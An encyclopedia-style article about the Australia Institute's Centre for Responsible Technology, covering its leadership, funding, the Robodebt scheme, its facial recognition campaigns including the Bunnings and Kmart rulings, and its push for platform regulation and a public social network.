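# The Australia Institute's Centre for Responsible Technology

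## What the Centre was, who ran it and how it ended

The Centre for Responsible Technology was a small research and advocacy unit of The Australia Institute, a think tank in Canberra. From November 2019 it campaigned for tighter rules on digital technology, especially large online platforms and automated systems that make decisions about people. Peter Lewis, a social researcher and political campaign strategist, led it. In late 2023 Lewis and his main colleague, Jordan Guiao, took their work to Per Capita, a think tank in Melbourne, and the Institute now marks the Centre "Defunct" on its website.

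### The launch

The Institute launched the Centre on 20 November 2019 with a public talk, after a roundtable of people from business, unions, universities, non-government organisations and the media. Lewis appeared at the talk with Pia Andrews, a specialist in digital government, and Mark Andrejevic, who studies surveillance and the media. The Australia Institute's *The People vs Tech* took its title from the talk.

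In the Australia Institute's launch release, Lewis complained that digital disruption had gone ahead without limits because people assumed that technological change was good in itself and that any harm had to be accepted for the sake of progress. He said people in universities, governments and parts of business and civil society were already doing "incredible work" on the problem, but he thought they lacked a central place to share and debate ideas, free of the commercial interests of those who profit from more disruption. He wanted the Centre to fill that gap, which made it a convenor at least as much as a research body.

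Ben Oquist, then the Institute's executive director, said "network technology" had "stopped working for ordinary people". This was the Centre's usual term for online platforms and the data-driven services around them. His examples included teenage game addiction, the surveillance of workers and the compromising of elections. The Institute later said it had also set up the Centre because of the spread of fake news.

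Lewis and Oquist announced four opening themes. The Centre would help parents raise "healthy digital kids", draw up frameworks for organisations that hold people's data, study how AI would affect Australian jobs, and work on "rebuilding the public square", meaning the shared space for political argument that had largely moved onto private platforms. The list did not include facial recognition, which later became one of the Centre's main campaigns, or generative AI, which was barely a public issue in 2019.

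The Centre also opened with a poll. According to the Australia Institute's *New Research Shows Public Concern Over Data Harvesting*, three quarters of respondents were uncomfortable with platforms selling information to other businesses, and two thirds were uncomfortable with platforms using personal information to tailor products and services. Discomfort is a fairly weak measure, because people can dislike a practice, keep using the service and have no view on whether Parliament should ban it. But a percentage fits easily into a headline, and the Centre polled again, notably in 2021 on automated decisions.

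### The Institute's money and politics

The Centre's parent, the Australia Institute, was founded in 1994 and is best known for its work on climate, tax and inequality. It is funded mostly by donations, which made up A$6.29 million, or about 90 per cent, of its A$7.02 million revenue in the year to June 2021, according to its *Annual Report 2020-21* (2022). Commissioned research brought in A$185,030. Another A$459,257 came from federal pandemic stimulus, and the board later resolved to return A$407,400 of it.

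The accounts list types of income but don't name donors. Some funders are known, however, including the Social Justice Fund, whose founder, David Morawetz, sat on the Institute's board during the Centre's first years. The Australia Institute now counts more than 21,000 financial supporters a year, including people who buy its books and essays. It accepts no donations or commissioned work from political parties.

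The accounts have no separate line for the Centre, so it is unknown how much of this money reached it. *The Australia Institute*, a page on the Centre's website, only repeated its parent's general statement about donations, grants and commissioned research. No budget or list of backers for the Centre appears to be public, which is awkward for an organisation that regularly demanded transparency.

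The Institute's politics are easier to identify. The Australia Institute's *Annual Report 19–20* (2022) quotes Jim Chalmers, then Labor's shadow treasurer, telling an Institute audience in Brisbane that it had become "one of, if not the dominant progressive think tank" in the country. Opponents call it "leftist" or "left leaning". In the Australia Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), its chair, John McKinnon, chose "progressive" if people must use an adjective.

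A more pointed criticism is that the Institute is too close to the Greens, the environmental party to Labor's left. Oquist and Richard Denniss, who succeeded him as executive director in 2022, had both worked for the former Greens leader Bob Brown. Clive Hamilton, the founding director, stood as a Greens candidate in 2009. Barbara Pocock, deputy chair until March 2021, became a Greens senator in 2022. *The Australian*, a national newspaper, reported these links in November 2023, and critics, some of them in the Labor Party, add that the Institute and the Greens agree on tax, climate, energy and defence. The Institute replies that it has no formal political affiliation and that it supports or attacks any party's policies based on its research.

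The careers are documented, but it is much harder to show that they bias the research, since two organisations can reach the same view of a tax cut independently. The Institute's reply is a better answer to a charge of party control than to a charge of shared outlook.

The Centre described itself on the Australia Institute's *Centre for Responsible Technology* page as independent, non-partisan and "research driven". It was non-partisan in a narrow sense. Its parent took no party money, and in its most prominent fight the Centre backed a conservative government's bill, the News Media Bargaining Code, which was meant to make large platforms pay news publishers. But the Centre was never neutral about its subject. On the same page it promised to press governments and technology companies to correct an "imbalance of power and knowledge" between technology and the people who use it, so its reports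 are best read as advocacy.

"Independent" needs a similar qualification. Lewis (2022) described the Centre to a parliamentary committee as an independent think tank "under the auspices of" the Institute. It was hardly independent of the Institute, which housed it, though it may have been independent of the technology industry and of government.

### Lewis and Guiao

Lewis took on the Centre while remaining a director of Essential, a communications and polling business whose research arm carried out the launch poll. The Institute said from the start that he would continue his work there. He also wrote a regular column for *Guardian Australia* and had published *Webtopia*, a book on what had gone wrong with the internet. As late as July 2024, Per Capita's *Rebuilding the Public Square, with Peter Lewis* (2024) described him as Essential's owner and director.

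The double role helped a small unit, because Lewis knew how to write a poll question and had a newspaper column in which to discuss the answers. It also meant that the head of an advocacy body helped run the company that supplied some of its evidence. The Institute spent A$140,123 on polling across all its programmes in 2020-21, but the published accounts do not break that figure down by supplier, so an outsider cannot tell what share, if any, went to Essential. The overlap is a reason to check the wording of the questions before relying on the answers, though it does not make the polls wrong.

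Guiao, the Centre's research fellow, was a digital strategist who had earlier headed social media at public broadcasters, so he knew the platforms from working for organisations that depended on them for their audience. He and Lewis also produced the Centre's one book, *The Public Square Project*, a collection of pieces by scholars, industry experts, writers and activists.

### How the Centre worked

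Much of the Centre's output responded to discussion papers from government departments and regulators. It would send in a submission and issue a media release setting out its main demands. Its response to a paper from the Australian Human Rights Commission is typical. In the Australia Institute's *Stronger Controls Around Artificial Intelligence Needed*, the Centre endorsed the Commission's general direction and listed the safeguards it wanted. Lewis then linked the issue to Robodebt, the automated welfare debt scheme that was already a scandal.

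Alongside its submissions, the Centre published short research reports, on topics such as possible Chinese government influence on Twitter, as well as polls and the occasional advertisement. It also ran a webinar, *Burning Platforms*, which it released as a podcast. According to the Australia Institute's *Burning Platforms* page, the regular panel was Lewis, Lizzie O'Shea of the campaign group Digital Rights Watch and Dan Stinton of *Guardian Australia*. Specialists joined them as guests. In April 2023, for example, the legal academic Katharine Kemp discussed her work on fertility apps that harvest their users' data.

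The Institute's own webinars gave the Centre a larger audience. More than 50,000 people registered for the series after it began in March 2020. In the Australia Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), held on 28 May, Lewis and O'Shea shared a panel with Ed Santow, the Human Rights Commissioner whose proposals the Centre was promoting. Lewis had described this convening role at the launch, and it worked to the extent that officials took part, but the participants were sympathetic to the Centre. *Guardian Australia* published Lewis's column, supplied a regular panellist and, as a news publisher, had a commercial interest in the payments from platforms that the Centre campaigned for.

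How far the Centre's work could change the law depended on Australia's consultation system, which gives outsiders many chances to comment but doesn't guarantee a result. A department, regulator or parliamentary committee publishes questions, invites written answers by a deadline, and usually publishes most of the submissions. Committees also call some submitters to a hearing, which is how Lewis came to give evidence to the House of Representatives inquiry into social media and online safety on 28 January 2022. The inquiry then reports, with recommendations the government can accept, shelve or ignore. If ministers decide to legislate, they often release a draft bill for another round of comment before Parliament votes.

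This can take years. During the Institute's long campaign for a national anti-corruption commission, the Coalition government issued a consultation paper in December 2018 but did not release a draft bill until November 2020. The draft drew 333 submissions. The Coalition lost office without legislating, and a Labor government passed a law in November 2022, as the Australia Institute's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) recounts. The media code became law faster. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national competition regulator, had spent 18 months on the inquiry behind it. The government first tried a voluntary code, then made it compulsory when negotiations with the platforms were disappointing, and both houses had passed it by February 2021.

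Submissions matter most when a government already wants to act and is choosing among options. Otherwise they mainly keep a recommendation under discussion until a more sympathetic minister takes office. Lewis seems to have understood the Centre's job in roughly this way. He told the House committee that much of the thinking on online harms had "already been done" and that government had yet to act on it. The Centre could often take a policy that the Human Rights Commission or the ACCC had drafted and ask, repeatedly and in public, why nobody had adopted it. This makes the Centre's influence hard to separate from that of the bodies it quoted.

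### Closure and the move to Per Capita

The Centre stopped work in the second half of 2023. This date is inferred from its listed activities, as neither the Institute nor Per Capita appears to have announced a closure. The latest event under *Past events* was on 21 April 2023, and the last publication listed is the Centre's *Submission* to a federal consultation on "safe and responsible AI", from July 2023.

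On 12 December 2023, Lewis and Guiao introduced a new Centre of the Public Square in a post for Per Capita. They signed it with new titles, Lewis as convenor and Guiao as responsible technology director, and thanked the Institute for supporting their work with the old Centre "over the past few years". They gave no reason for the move.

The Institute's records fit this timing. Its annual report for July 2023 to June 2024 had chapters on its economics, climate, security and democracy programmes, and on its labour research unit, the Centre for Future Work. The Centre for Responsible Technology had no chapter in that report or the next year's. A contents list is weak evidence, and the "Defunct" label is undated. The December post is stronger evidence, since by then both of the Centre's leading figures held positions elsewhere.

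At Per Capita the two men wanted to build things as well as criticise them. The Centre of the Public Square would push for policies that give communities more say over technology, including control of their own data. It would also run pilot projects to test better ways for citizens to argue and decide together, and eventually grow these into a lasting community with its own platform. Lewis had tried something similar in June 2022 with Civility, an online tool for public engagement that he introduced on *Burning Platforms*. The first pilot, with the Australian Disability Dialogue, brought together academics, people in the national disability insurance scheme and their families. The founders blamed platform algorithms for the failure of the Yes campaign in the 2023 referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, but offered no evidence. *Burning Platforms* also moved across, with Lewis, O'Shea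 and Stinton still on the panel, according to Per Capita's *The Centre of the Public Square*.

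## Automated decisions and facial recognition, 2020 to 2022

The Centre's first long campaign grew out of the Human Rights Commission's "Human Rights and Technology" project, which Ed Santow started in 2018. The Commission published a discussion paper and took submissions until 10 March 2020, according to the public broadcaster SBS.

### The 2020 submission

The Centre wanted binding law because it did not trust voluntary ethics codes to protect the public. According to the Australia Institute, the Centre asked for a process to stop AI systems discriminating by gender, race or class, and for a "Technology Impact Statement" before anyone launched a new system. It wanted a named human to authorise every automated decision and answer for it. It also called for a moratorium on facial recognition until those safeguards existed.

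Lewis compared AI to cars and pharmaceuticals, which have to pass safety checks before they reach the public. The comparison is good but incomplete. A medicines regulator can refuse to approve a drug, and Lewis did not say who would have that power over an AI system. This omission matters for the Centre's largest claim, which was about Robodebt.

The submission is probably the paper "I, Robodebt". The Australia Institute's research list, *Digital Technology & the Internet*, has it under March 2020, the month submissions closed. Lewis also used Robodebt as his main example when he announced the submission. The list has no description of the paper, so the match is an inference.

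### Would these rules have stopped Robodebt?

Lewis said the "debacle could have been avoided" if the Centre's principles had been in place. Whether that is true depends partly on where the scheme went wrong.

Centrelink, the welfare agency, compared the yearly income in people's tax records with the income they had declared while on benefits. This was lawful because, as the Australian National University (ANU) noted in a legal submission, officials may use data matching to decide whom to investigate. But where the two figures differed, the system wrongly treated a person's average fortnightly income over the year as what they had earned each fortnight, and calculated a debt from it.

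In a simplified example, a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$300 a fortnight. (These figures are invented, and the real income tests were more complicated.) She truthfully reports no income for her 13 fortnights on the benefit and receives the full A$600 each time. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income her benefit would have been 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 300), or A$250. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$350 a fortnight and a debt of A$4,550 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

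The same calculation would have been right if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed because the academic year straddles two tax years. He recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* warning of the problem in 2017 and thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

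The law required officials to establish what a person had earned in the fortnight in question, which they could not do from an annual figure. According to LSJ, a legal magazine, officials had rarely used averaging before Robodebt, and then usually with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money.

The impact statement was the Centre's proposal most likely to catch this. A department that ran the formula on a few hundred old cases with known fortnightly earnings would have seen false debts almost at once. But the Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was known from its inception to be inconsistent with social security law, as Schneider recounts in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Lizzie O'Shea said at the Australia Institute webinar in May 2021 that officials knew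 before the launch that the number of notices would rise tenfold, and carried on. People willing to do that could also have written a reassuring impact statement, so it would have needed an outside reviewer with the power to block the launch.

The effect of requiring a named human is harder to judge. If that person had to see evidence for each fortnight before signing, the scheme could not have run at anything like its scale. If one manager could sign for thousands of debts at once, little would have changed, except that there would have been someone to blame. A name might still have helped people challenge their debts. UTS (2023), in a commentary on the Royal Commission's findings, noted that the letters did not explain how Centrelink had arrived at a debt, which made it very hard to challenge.

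A discrimination check would probably have missed Robodebt's fault, which lay in its treatment of irregular earnings, though the Centre's inclusion of "class" brings the check closer to catching it. The facial recognition moratorium was irrelevant to Robodebt. Binding rules already existed, and the scheme broke one. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the final report, records that the scheme gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the income provisions of the Social Security Act. Santow told the webinar that existing law already largely required fair and accountable decisions, and that the difficulty was in applying it.

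The claim was too strong, because the Centre's rules would have made Robodebt harder to launch and easier to contest but would not have stopped a government determined to go ahead. The government had continued the scheme despite heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. It stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, about four months before the Centre's submission was due.

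Carney concluded in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that later reforms have the same weakness, because they protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons such schemes arise. The Centre's successors were still working on the question in early 2025, when Per Capita sent its *Submission to the Consultation Paper on the Use of Automated Decision-Making* to the Attorney-General's Department. In June 2026 the Human Technology Institute, a university research body in Sydney, objected to a bill on the national disability insurance scheme. Its summary in *Our recent policy submissions* calls the scope of automated decisions in the bill "unprecedented".

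### The Commission's moratorium and the Centre's

The Australian Human Rights Commission finished its project in May 2021 with 38 recommendations, including a new AI Safety Commissioner and a right to be told when AI is used in a decision. In the Commission's *Australians Deserve Technology that Protects Human Rights* (2021), Santow also called for a moratorium on "some high-risk uses" of facial recognition. Which uses the moratorium would cover depends on how the software works.

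Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a template and compares it with other images. *Australians like facial recognition for ID* (Andrejevic, 2024) explains that the result is a probability of a match, never a plain yes or no. One-to-one recognition checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone. One-to-many recognition searches for a person in a crowd or a database.

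The second use produces more mistakes because it involves so many comparisons. If a system wrongly flags one in 10,000 innocent visitors, it will produce 100 false alerts when a million of them walk past the camera. If people on the watchlist make only 50 visits, at least two thirds of the alerts will be wrong, despite the low error rate.

Santow told the webinar that one-to-many recognition was much less accurate than people supposed, and that it did worse on women, people with darker skin and people with disability. Santow also thought that even a perfect system would bring Australia closer to a surveillance state if police used it widely. O'Shea doubted that anyone should want the systems to become more accurate, since that would make them more powerful.

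The Commission designed its moratorium to address these worries. In the passage quoted by Biometric Update's *Australian HRC calls for partial facial recognition moratorium, new AI oversight*, the moratorium covers only decisions that affect "legal or similarly significant rights" and lasts until Parliament passes a law with effective human rights safeguards. The Centre's version was much broader. In 2020 it endorsed a moratorium on the "development" of facial recognition, and in May 2021 Lewis again asked for an immediate pause on development, which, read literally, would have stopped work on phone locks that use facial recognition.

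Lewis knew about the difference, because he described the proposal to the webinar audience as a moratorium on "high impact" facial recognition. The looser wording was probably a campaigner's shorthand, but with it the Centre invoked the Commission's authority for something the Commission had not recommended.

### The May 2021 poll

The Centre released a poll to coincide with the Commission's report. Essential Research asked 1,100 Australians about three of the measures, according to The Australia Institute's *Majority of Australians Support Limits on Artificial Intelligence and Facial Recognition Technology*. The last column below is 100 minus the sum of support and opposition.

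| Measure | Support | Oppose | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause facial recognition until safeguards are in place | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Human oversight and accountability for all automated government decisions | 62% | 12% | 26% |
| Require all AI to comply with anti-discrimination law | 60% | 13% | 27% |

For a random sample of 1,100, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,100), or about 3 percentage points. Weighting widens it slightly. Essential Research's *The Essential Report* (2021) gives an effective sample of 1,024 for a similar online poll of 1,094 people that September, and the margin is still about 3 points. All three majorities stay above 50 per cent after subtracting that margin. The formula doesn't cover errors from recruiting people online or from the questions.

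The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. The Institute's release paraphrased the questions and left the detail to a separate polling brief. upstart, a student news site, described the first measure as a pause until further rules could ensure people's privacy. If the question was worded like that, respondents learned from it that safeguards were missing, and agreeing was the cautious answer. More than a quarter took no side on any of the measures, which suggests many had no settled view. The release identified Lewis only as the Centre's director and omitted his post at Essential, though the Institute mentioned both jobs when it introduced him at the webinar.

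Later polls also found unease about AI, but their questions were different. Lyons-Jones, who oversees the Lowy Institute's annual poll, reported in 2026 that 64 per cent of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, up 12 points from 2024, while 34 per cent thought the opposite. Comparing the Lowy figure with the Centre's 62 per cent doesn't show that concern rose, because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want a human to check welfare decisions.

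The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, asked 1,504 adults in 2026 which uses of AI with personal information they accepted. OAIC's *Digital technologies* (2026) reports that 64 per cent accepted fraud detection and 37 per cent accepted facial recognition or other biometric identification. Automated decisions about eligibility for loans or benefits were the least accepted use. Andrejevic's survey of more than 2,000 people found that support for facial recognition also varied by use. About 75 per cent supported using it to identify criminal suspects, but most opposed using it to track shoppers. Almost three quarters said they knew little about the technology, which is a reason to treat all of these numbers with caution.

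The wording of a question can greatly change a poll's result. Bunnings, a hardware chain, cites research in New Zealand in which 93 per cent supported facial recognition if it improved safety by more than 10 per cent. That question assumed the benefit, much as the Centre's seems to have assumed the danger. Biometric Update's *Australia's OAIC rules on Kmart's use of facial recognition* reported on a news site's poll taken after Bunnings released footage of assaults on its staff, in which 78 per cent of nearly 11,000 respondents backed the chain's cameras. Those respondents selected themselves, so the large sample doesn't make the result representative.

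Measuring a trend requires asking comparable samples the same question. Lowy has such a series for 2024 to 2026 and the OAIC has another, but the Centre's poll is not part of either. In the OAIC series, the share of people naming facial recognition among the biggest privacy risks rose from 27 per cent in 2023 to 45 per cent in 2026.

### Home quarantine

In 2021, soon after the demand for a pause, South Australia began a trial of a phone app that used location data and facial recognition to check periodically that people in home quarantine during the pandemic were at home. Other states also announced trials, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Rights groups call for stronger privacy protections in home quarantine apps* (2021). Western Australia was already using the same combination.

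The Centre opposed using facial recognition for home quarantine outright, but set out terms in case governments went ahead. In *Government's forced rollout of facial recognition for home quarantine needs strict limits*, it asked them to use the software only for quarantine, limit it to one-to-one checks, obtain proper consent and set an expiry date for the images. It also wanted stronger state privacy laws and an expert group to scrutinise the technology.

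These terms were more careful than the Centre's slogans because they accepted in practice Santow's distinction between the two kinds of recognition. The worry about wider use was reasonable. Police in several states had already accessed COVID check-in data for routine investigations, according to the summary of the Centre's releases on The Australia Institute's page *No 'Responsible AI' without transparency and accountability*. Consent was the weak point, because people whose alternative was a quarantine hotel could not choose very freely.

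### Bunnings and Kmart

In June 2022 CHOICE, a consumer group, asked 25 large retailers about facial recognition and concluded that Bunnings, the discount chain Kmart and the electronics chain The Good Guys were using it on customers. Lewis demanded an immediate moratorium the same day, saying in an Australia Institute release that it was "not good enough" for a business to cite theft when the public did not know how it stored the data or whether it sold the data on.

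He again presented this as the Commission's own recommendation. That was debatable, because the Commission's moratorium covered only decisions that affected someone's legal or similarly significant rights, and it isn't obvious that being turned away from a hardware store affects such rights.

Bunnings and Kmart soon stopped using facial recognition, but Bunnings continued to defend it. According to CHOICE, Bunnings managing director Mike Schneider told the media that staff banned customers who threw punches or pulled weapons, and that "a ban isn't effective if it's hard to enforce". This is the retailers' best point, because software can check faces against a list of banned customers that no cashier could memorise.

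The Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled against Bunnings in 2024. The company had scanned the faces of everyone who entered any of more than 60 stores between 2018 and 2021, and compared them with a list of people it considered high-risk. It scanned hundreds of thousands of people, according to InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026). Kind found that it had collected sensitive information without consent, given poor notice and lacked proper policies.

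In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can replace such rulings, overturned the finding on consent. It upheld the rest, including Kind's view that the Privacy Act applies even when a system keeps a face for only a moment. According to the OAIC, the Tribunal used the same three tests as Kind: whether the technology worked against repeat offenders, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the intrusion was proportionate. It weighed them differently because Bunnings had a serious problem with violence and its large stores stocked axes and drills. Kind did not appeal. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, Kind told other retailers to treat the case as a useful example "rather than a green light".

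Kmart's case shows why the purpose of facial recognition matters. Kmart used it in 28 stores from June 2020 to July 2022 to catch refund fraud, according to iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy*. In August 2025 Kind ruled that this was unlawful because Kmart had less intrusive ways to deal with false refunds, the system was of "limited utility", and it had scanned thousands of people whom nobody suspected, according to Capital Brief's *Kmart's use of facial recognition tech was unlawful*. Kmart replied that thefts were increasing and often involved violence against staff. Kind ordered an apology but did not seek a fine, according to CHOICE's *Kmart's facial recognition technology broke the law, commissioner rules*. The Tribunal will hear Kmart's challenge in early 2027, according to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition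 in retail spaces* (2026).

Bunnings has not waited for that, announcing on 1 December 2026 that it would bring facial recognition to most of its Australian stores, starting in South Australia in February 2027. It says that if someone does not match its watchlist, it will delete their data within two seconds. Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia* (2026) reports that the company counted 8,066 threatening, aggressive or violent incidents in its Australian stores in 2025-26.

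Bunnings also says that repeat offenders caused 28 per cent of violent or aggressive incidents over the past five years, according to the Kyabram Free Press article *Bunnings to scan shoppers with facial recognition tech*. If that share held in 2025-26, it would come to about 2,260 incidents. A watchlist could have prevented roughly that many at most, and the true figure would be lower because repeat offenders aren't on the list the first time. Preventing even a fraction of those incidents would matter a good deal to staff. Lauren Perry, a technology policy specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, still thinks it disproportionate to scan millions of shoppers for a short watchlist.

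Coles and Woolworths, the two largest supermarket chains, confirmed in August 2026 that they had tested facial recognition, though neither has announced a rollout in Australian stores. The Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026) notes that Australia still has no law specifically on facial recognition. The general Privacy Act is therefore the main law that applies. Parliament has restricted one-to-many searches of the national face database, but the states keep their own databases.

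Nobody imposed the moratorium. In June 2026, police in Western Australia began a live trial of facial recognition from a marked van without consulting the state's privacy commissioner, according to McConvey (2026) in *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial*. Santow had used policing as his example in 2021 when he explained the purpose of the moratorium.

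## Google, Facebook and the public square, 2019 to 2022

The Centre criticised Google and Facebook from the month it launched and in most of its later work. After the 2019 federal election, *Distorting the public square* (Guiao, 2019) called for tighter rules on political advertising on social media. By 2021 the Centre also wanted a publicly owned alternative to Facebook.

### Why the Centre objected to advertising

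Facebook sells advertisers access to its users, so it earns more the longer people stay and the more it knows about them. To keep them there, it shows them posts they are likely to react to. In an April 2021 discussion paper that shared its title with their later book, Lewis and Guiao argued that choosing posts this way favours "emotion over civility, fiction over fact". Users end up with competing versions of reality and little common ground for debate. The Centre's *Now we even outsource our civic life to Facebook* concluded that a global private corporation is an "untenable custodian" of civic space online.

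Guiao took his first examples from the 2019 election. Facebook let campaigns combine data on people's location, education and interests to choose who saw an advertisement, a practice known as micro-targeting. It also offered "dark" ads, which only the advertiser and the targeted users could see, so outsiders had trouble checking them. On Facebook, the Liberal Party falsely told fans of popular cars, including the Toyota Hilux, that Labor would bring in a "car tax". A false claim that Labor planned a "death tax" also spread widely, and Facebook refused Labor's requests to take it down.

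The car ad depended on Facebook's targeting tools. The death tax story spread partly because people shared it, and rules on paid advertising would not cover sharing. As Guiao pointed out, lying in a federal election advertisement was legal in any medium, so part of the problem was a gap in Australian electoral law.

The Centre gave too little evidence for the claim that attention rewards anger and falsehood. Lewis and Guiao cited a magazine essay and did not measure what Facebook's feed promoted. Better evidence came in October 2021, when a whistleblower told the US Senate that Facebook's leaders had ignored signs of harm, including from algorithms that drove anger and division. The Centre called for a royal commission, and Lewis compared the company to the tobacco industry. *Harms and risks of algorithms* (2023), by DP-REG, a forum of four Australian regulators, also lists the amplification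 of misinformation as a risk. It is still unclear how much of the anger in Australian politics is caused by the feed.

Even if the incentive is harmful, a commercial platform could still be a public forum, since newspapers and commercial television also sell attention to advertisers. Lewis and Guiao answered with the history of radio. John Reith, the BBC's first director general, wanted a broadcaster that served neither state propaganda nor private profit, and Australia later copied the model with the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC). That is a good precedent for adding a public network, but a weaker reason to think that regulation could not make a private one tolerable.

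The Centre used polls here too. In Essential's November 2019 poll, 73 per cent wanted platforms to ensure that political ads were factual, 66 per cent wanted to prevent micro-targeting and 60 per cent wanted to ban political ads on social media. Guiao printed the full question, which began with the statement that inaccurate ads had run in elections. That opening made respondents more likely to agree, though even on the ban, only 13 per cent were opposed.

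Lewis and Guiao were less careful with a 2021 poll. They reported that 57 per cent thought Facebook had too much power, but the poll's statement was that the largest platforms "have too much power and should be broken up". Anyone who agreed with only the first half had no good way to answer. In the same poll, 61 per cent wanted "better alternatives" to platforms like Facebook, but that statement did not mention public ownership or cost.

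### *Tech-xit* and the week without news

In 2019 the ACCC found that publishers depended on Google and Facebook for traffic but could not negotiate fair payment, according to *Australia*, an account by SOMO, a Dutch group that campaigns on corporate power. The ACCC then drafted a code to make both companies bargain. In August 2020 Google put a warning about the code at the top of its search page, and Facebook said it would stop Australians sharing news.

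Guiao wrote The Australia Institute's *Tech-xit* (2020) that October to assess what Australia would lose if Google and Facebook withdrew services. McIntyre (2020) summarised his ratings of how likely each withdrawal was in *What happens next if Facebook, Google pull from Australia*. Guiao thought it "likely" that Google would withdraw or curtail Google News, which would cause some disruption before the market settled. He also thought it "likely" that Facebook would remove news, and this worried him more, because almost a third of Australians used Facebook as their main news source and misinformation could fill the gap. He rated the loss of the companies' advertising services "unlikely" and the loss of all Google's products "highly unlikely". Lewis said in iStart's *Imagine life without Google* that, whether or not the two companies meant their threats, Australians should not be "held hostage"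 to them.

Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week from 18 February 2021. The block also affected the pages of state health departments, the Bureau of Meteorology and domestic violence services, during bushfire season and at the start of the COVID-19 vaccine rollout. Facebook said the wider removals were accidental, but SOMO, citing a whistleblower's leak, says the company meant the block to be disruptive.

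Guiao correctly predicted the block, although Facebook had announced it six months earlier. The block was too short to test his warning about misinformation. It also removed health and emergency pages, whereas in his key findings he had predicted trouble for health and education services if Google withdrew its software.

In January 2021, Google's local managing director, Mel Silva, told a parliamentary hearing that Google would withdraw Search from Australia if the code passed, but Search stayed. Google was also reportedly removing Australian news from some users' results as an "experiment". The Australia Institute polled 1,003 people about this and about the conduct of social media companies, and credits both polls to itself in its research list.

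One of *Tech-xit*'s three main proposals was to speed up the privacy and consumer reforms that the ACCC had recommended alongside the code. This proposal most directly challenged the platforms' business model, since a company that collects less data has less to offer advertisers. Progress was poor, and in 2023 the government refused to give people a right to opt out of surveillance-based advertising.

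Guiao also proposed auditing the government's reliance on the major platforms and capping the number of government contracts any technology provider could hold. The audit was sensible, but the cap seems crude, because one contract to run a hospital system's records could create more dependence than twenty small ones.

The most ambitious proposal was a public social network, housed at the ABC, that would not track its users or make money from their data.

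### A social network at the ABC

The Conversation's *Calls for an ABC-run social network to replace Facebook and Google* set out an immediate objection to the ABC plan. The ABC was already cutting more than 200 jobs to save A$84 million, and it had closed comment sections and forums largely because moderation cost too much. Twitter, by comparison, had raised roughly US$1.5 billion from investors, and even the big platforms could not reliably find and remove illegal content.

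Lewis and Guiao replied with the 2021 discussion paper, which gave the network three parts. People would discuss ABC programmes on the ABC's own sites, publish their own material in groups built around shared interests, and advise government through surveys, online town halls and citizens' juries. Each user would have one verified profile. The feed would draw only on users' activity within the network, with their consent, and would favour reliable and varied sources. Managers would judge the network more by what users learned and how they fared than by traffic.

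They accepted that moderating millions of profiles would be "prohibitively labour intensive" and suggested a mix of paid community managers and volunteers, as on Reddit. They proposed paying for this with cyber security funds, savings on government consultations and a tax on digital advertising, but they did not estimate the cost, which left The Conversation's objection unanswered.

Lewis and Guiao were also too hopeful about users. The ABC News app topped the download charts during Facebook's block, and they took this as a sign that the ABC could get most online Australians to use new functions. But a social network, unlike a news app, is of little use until other people join. Critics of a government might also distrust the channel to government, because a state-funded service would verify their identity and pass on their views.

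The plan owed much to Eli Pariser, an American activist who popularised the term "filter bubble" and wanted online spaces to work more like public parks. He joined Lewis and O'Shea for the paper's launch, according to The Australia Institute's *Remaking the Public Square* (2021). He also contributed to the book, which Melbourne University Press published later that year with the introduction "Big Tech vs Australia". Lewis and Guiao used it to extend the discussion from one network to the funding of journalism and the control of personal data. The ABC never built the network, and the two men later tried much smaller experiments at Per Capita.

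### Making the platforms pay for news

The News Media Bargaining Code, which Parliament passed in February 2021, lets the Treasurer designate a platform that has a large bargaining advantage over news publishers. A designated platform must negotiate with registered news businesses. If they cannot agree on a price, each side makes a final offer, and an arbitration panel normally has to choose one.

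This rule punishes extreme offers. Suppose a publisher demands A$12 million a year, the platform offers A$2 million and the panel thinks A$6 million would be fair. The panel picks A$2 million, because it is closer. A demand of A$9 million would have won. (The figures are invented.)

Facebook's block won it a way to avoid arbitration. The government amended the bill to require the Treasurer to consider deals a platform had already made and to give 30 days' notice before designating it. A platform that signed enough deals could hope to avoid designation and choose which publishers to pay.

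Facebook then refused to make deals with SBS and The Conversation. The Centre for Responsible Technology asked the government to bring Facebook under the Code, which in practice meant designating it. Lewis argued that the Code's premise was that an advertising monopoly should have to pay for public interest journalism. He had a good point, since the Code did little for weaker publishers if Facebook could choose which ones to pay. But designation risked another news block, and the government did not try it while the Centre was active.

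The platforms argued that they made far less from news than the ACCC estimated and gave publishers more in return. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, warned that the Code could break it by making sites pay for links. Leaver, an Australian internet researcher, agreed but thought the flaw could be fixed. SOMO, by contrast, argued that the final law was too weak and that the notice period would give companies a month to lobby and threaten again.

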